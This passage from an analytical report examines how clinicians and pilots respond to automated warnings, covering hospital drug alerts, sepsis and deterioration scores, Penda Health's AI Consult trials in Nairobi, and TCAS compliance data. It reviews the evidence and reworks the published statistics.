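Clinicians overrode more alerts in the urgent setting in two of these comparisons and fewer in the other three. Departments differ in their patients, drugs and staff, so the comparisons between them are weak evidence of how urgency affects overrides.

Emergency clinicians accepted 72 of 75 painkiller alerts, or 96%, but this may have been because they treated mostly patients who were new to these drugs, rather than because they were unusually willing to take advice. When patients had a record of taking such painkillers, clinicians accepted only 40% of alerts. Subtracting those cases from the published totals leaves 949 alerts for other patients, of which clinicians in all specialties accepted 912, or about 96%.

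Yoo and colleagues studied alerts in Seoul, where triage nurses score each patient from 1, the most urgent and severe, to 5. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts at level 1, and the rate rose at every step to 68.6% at level 5. The trend remained after adjusting for the doctor's rank and specialty, the patient's main complaint, and the types of alert and drug. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if urgency made doctors disregard warnings.

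However, the triage score combines urgency with severity, so hurry may have made doctors less attentive while the higher stakes made them more attentive. The way the study counted overrides could also have produced some of the trend, because doctors probably adjust doses more often for very sick patients anyway, and the study would have counted these adjustments as following the alert. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the study covered 102,887 alerts to 611 doctors.

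Experience did not make doctors more dismissive either. Doctors in training overrode 64.2% of alerts, compared with 55.9% for senior faculty.

The London study found the clearest sign of harm from hurry, and its interviews help explain it. Bell and colleagues observed 119 alerts, each asking the prescriber either to review a patient's antibiotics or to complete a form assessing the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode the blood clot alert 14 times out of 15 during ward rounds, compared with 6 out of 19 at other times. They overrode the antibiotic alert 76% of the time during rounds and 59% at other times, a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

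On a ward round, a senior doctor usually decides what to prescribe while a junior doctor types it in. The junior doctors told Bell and colleagues that they had no time to complete the blood clot form before the round moved to the next patient, and that they normally did the forms in the afternoon. One said of the alert's timing that "it's almost like it's set up to not be successful". Doctors who dismissed the alert therefore may not have disagreed with it, and many presumably completed the form a few hours later. Reviewing antibiotics, by contrast, was already part of the round.

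The division of labour also meant that senior doctors could decide on a prescription without seeing the alert it triggered. The alert went to someone who had less authority to change the prescription and was also trying to keep up with the round.

Dismissing these alerts could also lead to mistakes. The blood clot alert appeared for every drug and blocked the prescription until the doctor completed the form or chose to override it. One doctor who was entering many drugs forgot to select the override for one of them, so a patient did not get a potassium supplement. Interruptions like this take time from people who are already hurried, which can make the next alert harder to read.

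This was a small study of one specialty in a single hospital, and staff may have behaved differently because someone was watching. But its explanation fits the interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, where clinicians said that time pressure, irrelevant alerts and alerts that came at the wrong point in their work contributed to alert fatigue. One clinician dismissed a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart "with a very specific goal".

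### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

A doctor can often postpone a form about blood clots until the afternoon, but an anaesthetist warned that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall may have only minutes to prevent it.

The Hypotension Prediction Index is software that gives such warnings. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and scores the risk of hypotension, or low blood pressure, from 0 to 100. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* defines hypotension as an average arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute.

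*Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of the software in moderate- to high-risk surgery. The trial's results appeared in 2020. *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia* reports that anaesthetists used the index for 105 of the 214 patients, and that these patients had no less hypotension than the others.

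*The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* suggests that anaesthetists often did not follow the alerts and gives three possible reasons: the warning came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or the anaesthetists simply ignored the warning. Only the last is disregarding advice. The first two make each other worse, because instructions that take three minutes to work through are useless when the blood pressure will drop in two minutes. Kirlik's helicopter autopilot had a similar problem, as it took so long to set up that pilots could reasonably choose not to use it. The overall result cannot show which reason mattered most.

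Maheshwari and colleagues proposed lowering the score that triggers an alert and simplifying the treatment instructions. The trial of women with epidurals during labour followed this advice, setting the threshold at 75 and making the instructions as simple as possible. A lower threshold gives staff more time to act but also produces more alerts for patients whose blood pressure would not have fallen. Relieving time pressure this way may therefore give staff more reason to distrust the alerts.

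The later trial in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* found a clear reduction in hypotension. In the trial of 99 patients, anaesthetists in the index group followed a treatment plan that began when the score reached 85. The researchers measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg and for how long, averaged over the whole operation. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. In a four-hour operation, this is equivalent to about 4 minutes at 10 mmHg below the limit with the index and 12 minutes without it.

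This result shows that anaesthetists can use such warnings to prevent low blood pressure, at least when they also have a plan for treating it. The plan itself may have improved treatment, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the prediction. Patients in the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some alerts may therefore have led to unnecessary treatment that anaesthetists would have avoided by ignoring them.

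Researchers also disagree about how much the index adds to an ordinary blood pressure reading. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, write that randomised trials have found less hypotension with the index, but that researchers dispute the reliability of earlier studies of its accuracy. They compared the index with a simple alarm based on the patient's current pressure. If the alarm works about as well, an anaesthetist who watches the pressure and ignores the index loses little. The index's accuracy may also vary between types of operation. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a study of 20 liver transplant patients in which the index was less accurate than in earlier studies of other surgery.

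### Deciding who should answer the alarm

An anaesthetist watches one patient the whole time, but a nurse on an ordinary ward has several and may be busy with one when an alarm sounds for another. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed research on devices that continuously monitor ward patients. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mostly negative effects and 14 mostly positive ones. Frequent false alarms added to nurses' work, and some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

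Better predictions alone may not solve this problem. Suchi Saria, who develops systems for detecting sepsis early, argues in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that a model's success on past records is only a starting point, and that helping patients also depends on how the model fits into clinicians' work and whether doctors adopt it.

It is difficult to measure how much a prompt response to a sepsis alert helps, because doctors choose which alerts to answer first. They may respond fastest to patients with clear signs of infection, who may also be easier to treat, and take longer over patients with several illnesses. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. If patients whose doctors responded quickly survive more often than those whose doctors responded slowly or not at all, some or all of the difference could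 come from these other causes.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, reduced the burden on bedside staff by having nurses review alerts remotely first (HealthDay, 2020). When software identified a patient as being at high risk of getting worse, a remote nurse reviewed the patient's record and passed the findings to the hospital's rapid response team, a group with critical care skills that comes to the bedside when a ward patient is in trouble. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme and found that, among patients who reached the alert threshold, mortality was lower where the system was in use.

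A remote nurse can check the record without leaving another patient and can filter out many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts are true, and the nurse passes on 9 of the true ones and 21 of the false ones. The share of the rapid response team's alerts that are true rises from 10% to 30%, but the nurse misses one patient. The team then has a better reason to take each call seriously. But the check takes time and staff, so it is better suited to a patient who may get worse over several hours than to one whose heart has stopped.

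RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, skipped this step and automatically alerted the rapid response team instead of the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score that combines a patient's age with vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began testing the tool in February 2023, reduced its sensitivity because it produced too many alerts, and set the highest risk level at a score of 60.

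In 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation in *NEJM AI* of an AI tool that recalculated patients' scores every 15 minutes and notified the team when a patient reached the highest level. The evaluation covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

| Outcome among high-risk patients | Before the system | With the system |
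|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

The rate of transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower with the system. The unadjusted figures imply a reduction of about 24%:

1 − (18.6 / 81.4) / (23.1 / 76.9) ≈ 0.24

So some of the apparent improvement probably came from treating patients who were less likely to die in the first place.

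People still decided whether to act on the automatic notifications. More than 60% of high-risk stays had no rapid response call, even though the score was high enough to notify the team. Some teams may have looked at the record and decided that a visit was unnecessary, or known that the patient was already getting the right treatment. The system moved this decision from a nurse or doctor with other patients to a team whose job is to respond to emergencies.

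HIT Consultant (2026) wrote that the hospitals had "proved" that early bedside care could reverse patients' decline. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because staffing, treatments or other conditions may have changed at the same time. The increase in rapid response calls also seems too small to explain the fall in deaths by itself. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays. Stays with a rapid response call rose by 12.2 per 100, so more than one in four of these extra calls would have had to save a life to account for the whole improvement.

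That seems unlikely, though teams may also have responded earlier to some patients who would have had a call anyway. The researchers credited a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the medical record and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the result to "the partnership around the algorithm".

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated the same index with a method that deals better with other changes over time. Four general medicine units at one academic hospital used an alert that brought nurses and doctors together to discuss a patient when the patient's score passed a threshold. The researchers compared patients who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally sick, so a sudden difference in outcomes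 at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response to it.

According to the study's published summary, which covers 9,938 patients, the intervention lowered the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The method mainly measures the effect on patients near the threshold, so the effect on the sickest patients could be different.

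The two hospital groups used the same index but treated opposite changes in rapid response calls as success. In New Jersey, more calls meant help was reaching patients, while at the academic hospital, fewer calls could mean nurses and doctors had treated patients early enough to avoid an emergency. The number of calls therefore cannot show whether staff are heeding warnings unless the hospital has decided what they should do in response.

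The strongest evidence that ward warnings can save lives comes from a randomised trial described in NEJM Journal Watch. Researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early warning system that used machine learning to analyse what nurses recorded about their patients. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Earlier systems based on vital signs and other physical measurements had produced mixed results. One possible reason for the difference is that nurses tend to check and write about a patient more often when they are worried, so the software may have alerted doctors who were busy elsewhere to their concerns.

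## An AI safety check in busy Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on. Few patients are emergencies, so the clinics provide more evidence about workload than about urgency. The evidence is unusually good because Penda also recorded what its AI would have told clinicians who were not shown its advice.

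### When clinicians had to ask

Penda introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button in the medical record to have a large language model comment on the visit so far. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Use varied a lot between clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reported that in September 2024 clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic but 40.7% at Umoja 2.

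Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff at eight clinics. Nine staff members thought the tool could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them from going to ask a colleague. One compared it to a calculator, since "one plus one is instantly two when done mentally" but takes longer to key in. Slow internet caused further delays. These comments were about the length of consultations, not the queue outside, but they suggest that clinicians cared about speed. After staff complained that the responses were too long for a busy practice, Penda added a one-paragraph version. By September, clinicians used only this version in 58% of the visits where they consulted the tool, and only the most detailed version in 9%.

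Some clinicians skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This may be sensible when asking isn't worth the time, but a clinician who is confident but wrong will also see no reason to ask.

Clinicians who asked for advice did not always make changes either. In the safety review, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians examine 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the detailed version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in the record in response. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

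The same review found that clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the AI's 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but only 22% of its beneficial ones. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But in many of the most serious cases, the AI had failed to object to a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could adopt this advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change. Part of the gap may therefore come from clinicians sticking to their first plan.

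### The traffic light

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, introduced in January 2025, which checks every visit automatically. When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or leave unopened. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

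Timing was hard to get right. Penda considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because even better advice would be of little use after the decision.

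Penda also had to limit red alerts because early versions showed too many for gaps in the patient's history. The requests for missing details were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required much longer notes than clinicians normally wrote, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

### Fewer errors, after some coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits handled by 106 clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Korom and colleagues report results separately for the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool, and for the main period from March, when managers actively encouraged its use.

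| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction with the tool, main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. In the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, as calculated from the published figures. The 95% confidence intervals for the relative reductions are 7% to 24% for diagnostic errors and 7% to 18% for treatment errors.

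The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for those without it), so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This is a bigger concern for history-taking than for treatment, because a wrong prescription is still wrong however well the clinician describes the patient. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

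To see whether clinicians were acting on alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of all visits in which the AI's last response on at least one part of the record was red. At first, the rate was 35–40% among clinicians with the tool and about the same among those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Showing the alerts had therefore made little difference at that stage. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% with the tool and was still about 40% without it.

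OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the early neglect to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were. Korom and colleagues also point to slow responses when many clinicians used the system at once, and to some clinicians writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. These clinicians received the advice too late rather than rejecting it.

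Penda dealt with all these problems at about the same time. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others every week. Penda also told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. It publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

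The drop in the left-in-red rate is good evidence that the whole package worked, but every clinician with the tool received all of it, so the study cannot show which parts mattered. The evidence that coaching reduced errors is weaker. The difference between the two periods, calculated from the published intervals, is just short of statistical significance for treatment errors (p ≈ 0.07) and well short for diagnostic errors.

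Coaching also did not have a lasting effect on every clinician. The tenth who left the fewest visits in red went from leaving 20% or less to leaving none. The tenth who left the most had slipped back by the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped engaging with the tool.

### What a fall in red alerts means

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without the tool. The same software checked both groups, so a more lenient AI cannot explain the difference.

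This affects how to interpret the left-in-red rate, which can fall because clinicians fix more problems or because they cause fewer. At the start, about 37.5% of visits ended in red and 45% began in red. If clinicians had gone on leaving the same proportion unresolved, the fall in first alerts alone would have lowered the left-in-red rate to:

35% × (37.5 / 45) ≈ 29%

The actual rate was 20%, so the improvement came about equally from avoiding red alerts and from acting on them. By the same estimate, clinicians still did not resolve more than half of the visits that began in red (20 / 35 ≈ 57%). These figures are rough because a visit can begin in green and turn red later.

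Korom and colleagues think the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. First alerts about history-taking also became less frequent, which supports this, because clinicians take the history so early in the visit that previous alerts about the same patient could hardly have improved it. But clinicians may also have learned which wording avoids alerts, especially once managers were ranking them on red alerts. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. A clinician in that position could avoid the alert by prescribing tablets that the patient could not keep down.

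The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. This is somewhat reassuring, because visits that avoided red tended to have better treatment, though green did not guarantee it. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relationship to the error rate.

Learning can also make compliance look worse. Suppose that 45 of 100 visits trigger a red alert. Twenty are for missing vital signs, which clinicians always fix, and 25 are for disputed prescriptions, which they never change, so they resolve 44% of the alerts. If they learn to record vital signs before the alert appears, only the disputed alerts remain, and the share they resolve falls to zero even though they are no less attentive and their records have improved.

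### The two deaths

Korom and colleagues write that correct use of AI Consult could potentially have prevented two deaths during the study, but the details do not show that a clinician ignored a warning in either case.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group without the tool and never saw them.

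The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The AI recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

The reviewers also knew how both cases had ended. Nearly half of all visits triggered a red alert at that stage, so the colour alone did not distinguish these patients from many others who recovered. But the advice was specific and relevant, and following it might have helped.

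### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool made patients better off. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

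| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |
| Median consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, compared with clinicians without it.

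Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted rate was higher with the tool.

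Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference between the two groups because they were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

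### Why better plans may not have reduced failures

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. By the usual formula, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients and a matching increase in clinicians to confirm a 23% reduction in the odds of failure. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, which suggests he had a smaller effect or rarer events in mind.

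Unheeded advice probably also reduced the benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their responses unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in at most 232 of these, so in at least 484 they had followed some or all of it and the panel still disapproved. Complete refusals were much rarer than among the hospital doctors who override most drug alerts, but counting only those refusals would miss most of the responses the panel judged unjustified.

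Partial compliance also makes a benefit harder to detect. If clinicians act on only half of the useful advice, the benefit may be about half as large, and a trial would need about four times as many patients to detect it. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested ordinary use rather than what the tool could achieve with the earlier study's coaching.

Better decisions may also have had little effect on what the trial measured. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, and many common infections clear up regardless of the treatment plan. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later but rarely makes a difference within 14 days. Written plans improved, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in antibiotic use for patients with fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

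Some outcome measures may make good care look bad. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. A patient may therefore go elsewhere after a clinician takes the AI's advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic.

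The comparison group may also have already learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics with a new random assignment. Many of the officers assigned to work without the tool had probably just spent up to 11 weeks using it. Anything they had learned from it would make the tool look less useful, as with the Copenhagen dispatchers.

### Busy, but rarely urgent

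The low failure rate makes an emergency department a poor comparison. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, the people for whom a delay would matter most. Most clinicians had time to read a short alert, though reading it left less time for the next patient.

It is unclear how much time the tool adds to a visit. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the AI responded many times. For a clinician who sees five patients an hour, an extra 3.4 minutes each would add up to 17 minutes. In the trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in the trial may have become quicker with practice or spent less time acting on the alerts, or the two studies may have measured visits differently.

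Neither study randomised time pressure, so neither can show whether clinicians ignored more alerts because they were busy. The trial found no evidence that the tool's effect on treatment failure differed between day and night. But only 356 visits were at night, and night-shift clinicians are not necessarily busier.

Penda's records could provide a better test. Researchers could compare left-in-red rates during busy and quiet hours for clinicians with and without the tool. Visits may end in red more often during busy hours because hurried clinicians make more mistakes, but this should affect both groups. If the gap between the groups narrowed during busy hours, that would suggest a heavy workload made clinicians less responsive to the alerts.

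## Collision avoidance instructions to airline pilots

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, gives pilots instructions to avoid other aircraft. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of an instruction, whereas most of the clinicians in Nairobi had time to read a short alert.

TCAS works by fixed rules, but it is relevant here because it is one of the few urgent advisory systems where outsiders can measure whether users comply. When TCAS instructs a crew to climb, the aircraft also transmits the instruction to radar stations on the ground, which record what the aircraft does next.

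The best-known study of these recordings found that after eight seconds, crews were correctly following only 38% of instructions and flying in the opposite direction to about a third. After allowing for reaction time and how quickly an airliner can change its vertical speed, the study found that crews did nothing or moved the wrong way in about 10% of cases, so most of the apparent noncompliance was not defiance. In nearly a third of cases, crews moved the right way but too weakly.

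### From traffic alert to instruction

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses their replies to track each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and to estimate when it will be closest. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS gives a traffic alert. The crew should then look for that aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre, but not do so yet.

If the threat continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. According to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), the threshold for issuing one ranges from 15 seconds before closest approach at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. A voice announces the instruction, and a cockpit display shows which vertical speeds are safe. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while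 the other descends.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, expects crews to respond to a first advisory within 5 seconds and to a strengthened or reversed one within 2.5 seconds (*TTP Industry Alert Bulletin*, 2022). International rules require pilots to follow an advisory even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. American rules also let crews decline to follow an advisory once they have definitely seen the other aircraft.

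In core European airspace, advisories occur about once every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year gets one about every ten years. Alert fatigue is therefore less likely than in hospitals, but most pilots have little experience responding to a real advisory.

### What the European radar data show

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, collected a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. About 65% were instructions to level off, which TCAS often issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude next to another aircraft's.

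The study's first edition, published in 2020, used a strict test that counted a crew as following an instruction to climb if the aircraft was climbing at 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute after eight seconds (Drozdowski, 2020, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*). FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that crews followed 38% of advisories, did not follow 24% and flew in the opposite direction on 33%. For instructions to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 30%.

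The figure for opposite responses is misleading. Designers assume that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Aircraft that got an instruction to level off were often climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute. After eight seconds, a pilot who did exactly what the designers expect would still have a vertical speed of:

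2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet per minute

The strict test could count this as flying in the wrong direction. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) wrote in *What's Going On Up There*, an article on the first edition, that these crews had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. A closer look showed that most of the crews had levelled off late. In one example, the crew took more than 20 seconds to level off but still passed 952 feet above or below the other aircraft.

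The revised edition added a second test, which checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as it could have in the time available. The table gives the results of both tests for the 1,029 instructions to climb, descend or level off, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Response after 8 seconds | All, strict test | All, revised test | Climb or descend, revised test | Level off, revised test |
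|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 31% | 63% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 39% | 28% |
| None | not counted separately | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% | under 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an online summary last modified in March 2025, still gives these overall results. Airline crews did somewhat better than others. On the revised test, they responded correctly to 59% of advisories and did not respond to 6%, compared with 40% and 16% for crews of business aircraft.

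Radar gives only a rough measure of how quickly a crew responds. The system updates about every four seconds, and the messages have no exact timestamps, so a crew that seems to have taken eight seconds may have taken eleven. The software also smooths altitudes and vertical speeds. Flight recorder data would be more precise, but airlines seldom share it.

A correct response also does not show that the advisory changed what the crew did. Many aircraft told to level off were about to do so anyway, because they had nearly reached their assigned altitude. A crew already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute can follow an instruction to climb without changing anything. Crews in level flight provide a better test, because they have to change the aircraft's path to comply. Of the 38 crews in level flight who were told to climb or descend, 2 responded correctly and 24 made no measurable change. The group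 is small, but the result suggests that the overall figures may overstate how much crews respond to the advice.

### Refusing, responding weakly and misunderstanding

Of the 63 crews who had not responded within eight seconds to an instruction to climb or descend, 41 still had an active advisory four seconds later. Only one of these had begun to comply, so a slightly slow reaction does not explain most of the non-responses. The radar data cannot show whether the crews refused, failed to notice the advisory or could not safely follow it.

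Weak responses seem to have a different cause. Of the 66 crews who had responded weakly to an instruction to climb or descend and still had an active advisory four seconds later, only 6 had reached the expected response. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes flight-recorder data on 79 advisories at four European airlines. Pilots began to respond after about five seconds on average, but mostly manoeuvred more gently than the designers assume. These pilots had accepted the advice in time. They may have been trying not to throw passengers about, or may have been unused to flying an airliner so abruptly.

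Some crews misunderstand the instruction. Older versions of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to reduce it. OPSGROUP's *TCAS Trouble* reports that many crews increased it instead. The current version uses "Level off", which may partly explain why opposite responses were so rare on the revised test.

EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots in 2017 to learn why crews depart from advisories (RAs). About 36% had received an advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of these pilots had been involved in at least one that the crew did not follow, or did not follow exactly. EUROCONTROL's leaflet *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports this as "15% of RAs not followed", but the figure is a share of pilots, some of whom had received several advisories. The online summary *TCAS RA Survey* puts the share of advisories not followed at about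 11%.

This is close to the radar data, in which pilots gave no response or the opposite response to 10% of advisories. The agreement may be partly luck, since the survey was voluntary and relied on memory. But it makes sense if pilots remember deciding not to follow an advisory and do not realise when they have followed one too gently.

The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Another 15% of these advisories ended before the crew could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was too close to the ground. Only the first reason clearly involves trusting one's own judgment over the machine's, and international rules do not accept it as valid.

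The rule exists partly because a crew can be looking at the wrong aircraft. Ignoring an advisory can also make the advisory given to the other crew wrong. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite an instruction to climb, and its crew reported that they could see the other aircraft throughout. The other crew had begun to descend as instructed, so their TCAS had to switch its instruction to a climb.

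Seeing the other aircraft probably does not explain all the refusals. Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews also failed to follow instructions at high altitude, where other aircraft are harder to see because they approach faster than at low altitude.

### Compliance in the United States

In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) studied 80,955 American encounters in which the first instruction was to climb or descend. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft was moving in the right direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. Only 56% of crews passed this test, although it is much easier than the European one.

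In about a third of the encounters, the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Pilots there can often see the other aircraft, and following an instruction to climb usually means abandoning the landing. Excluding these encounters, the response rate was 62%. The American business aviation association NBAA (2012) reported a similar rate of 65–70% for advisories that required a manoeuvre.

About 73% of the European crews made at least some change in the right direction after an instruction to climb or descend. American crews may comply less often because their rules let them rely on sight, but the two studies' tests are too different to be sure.

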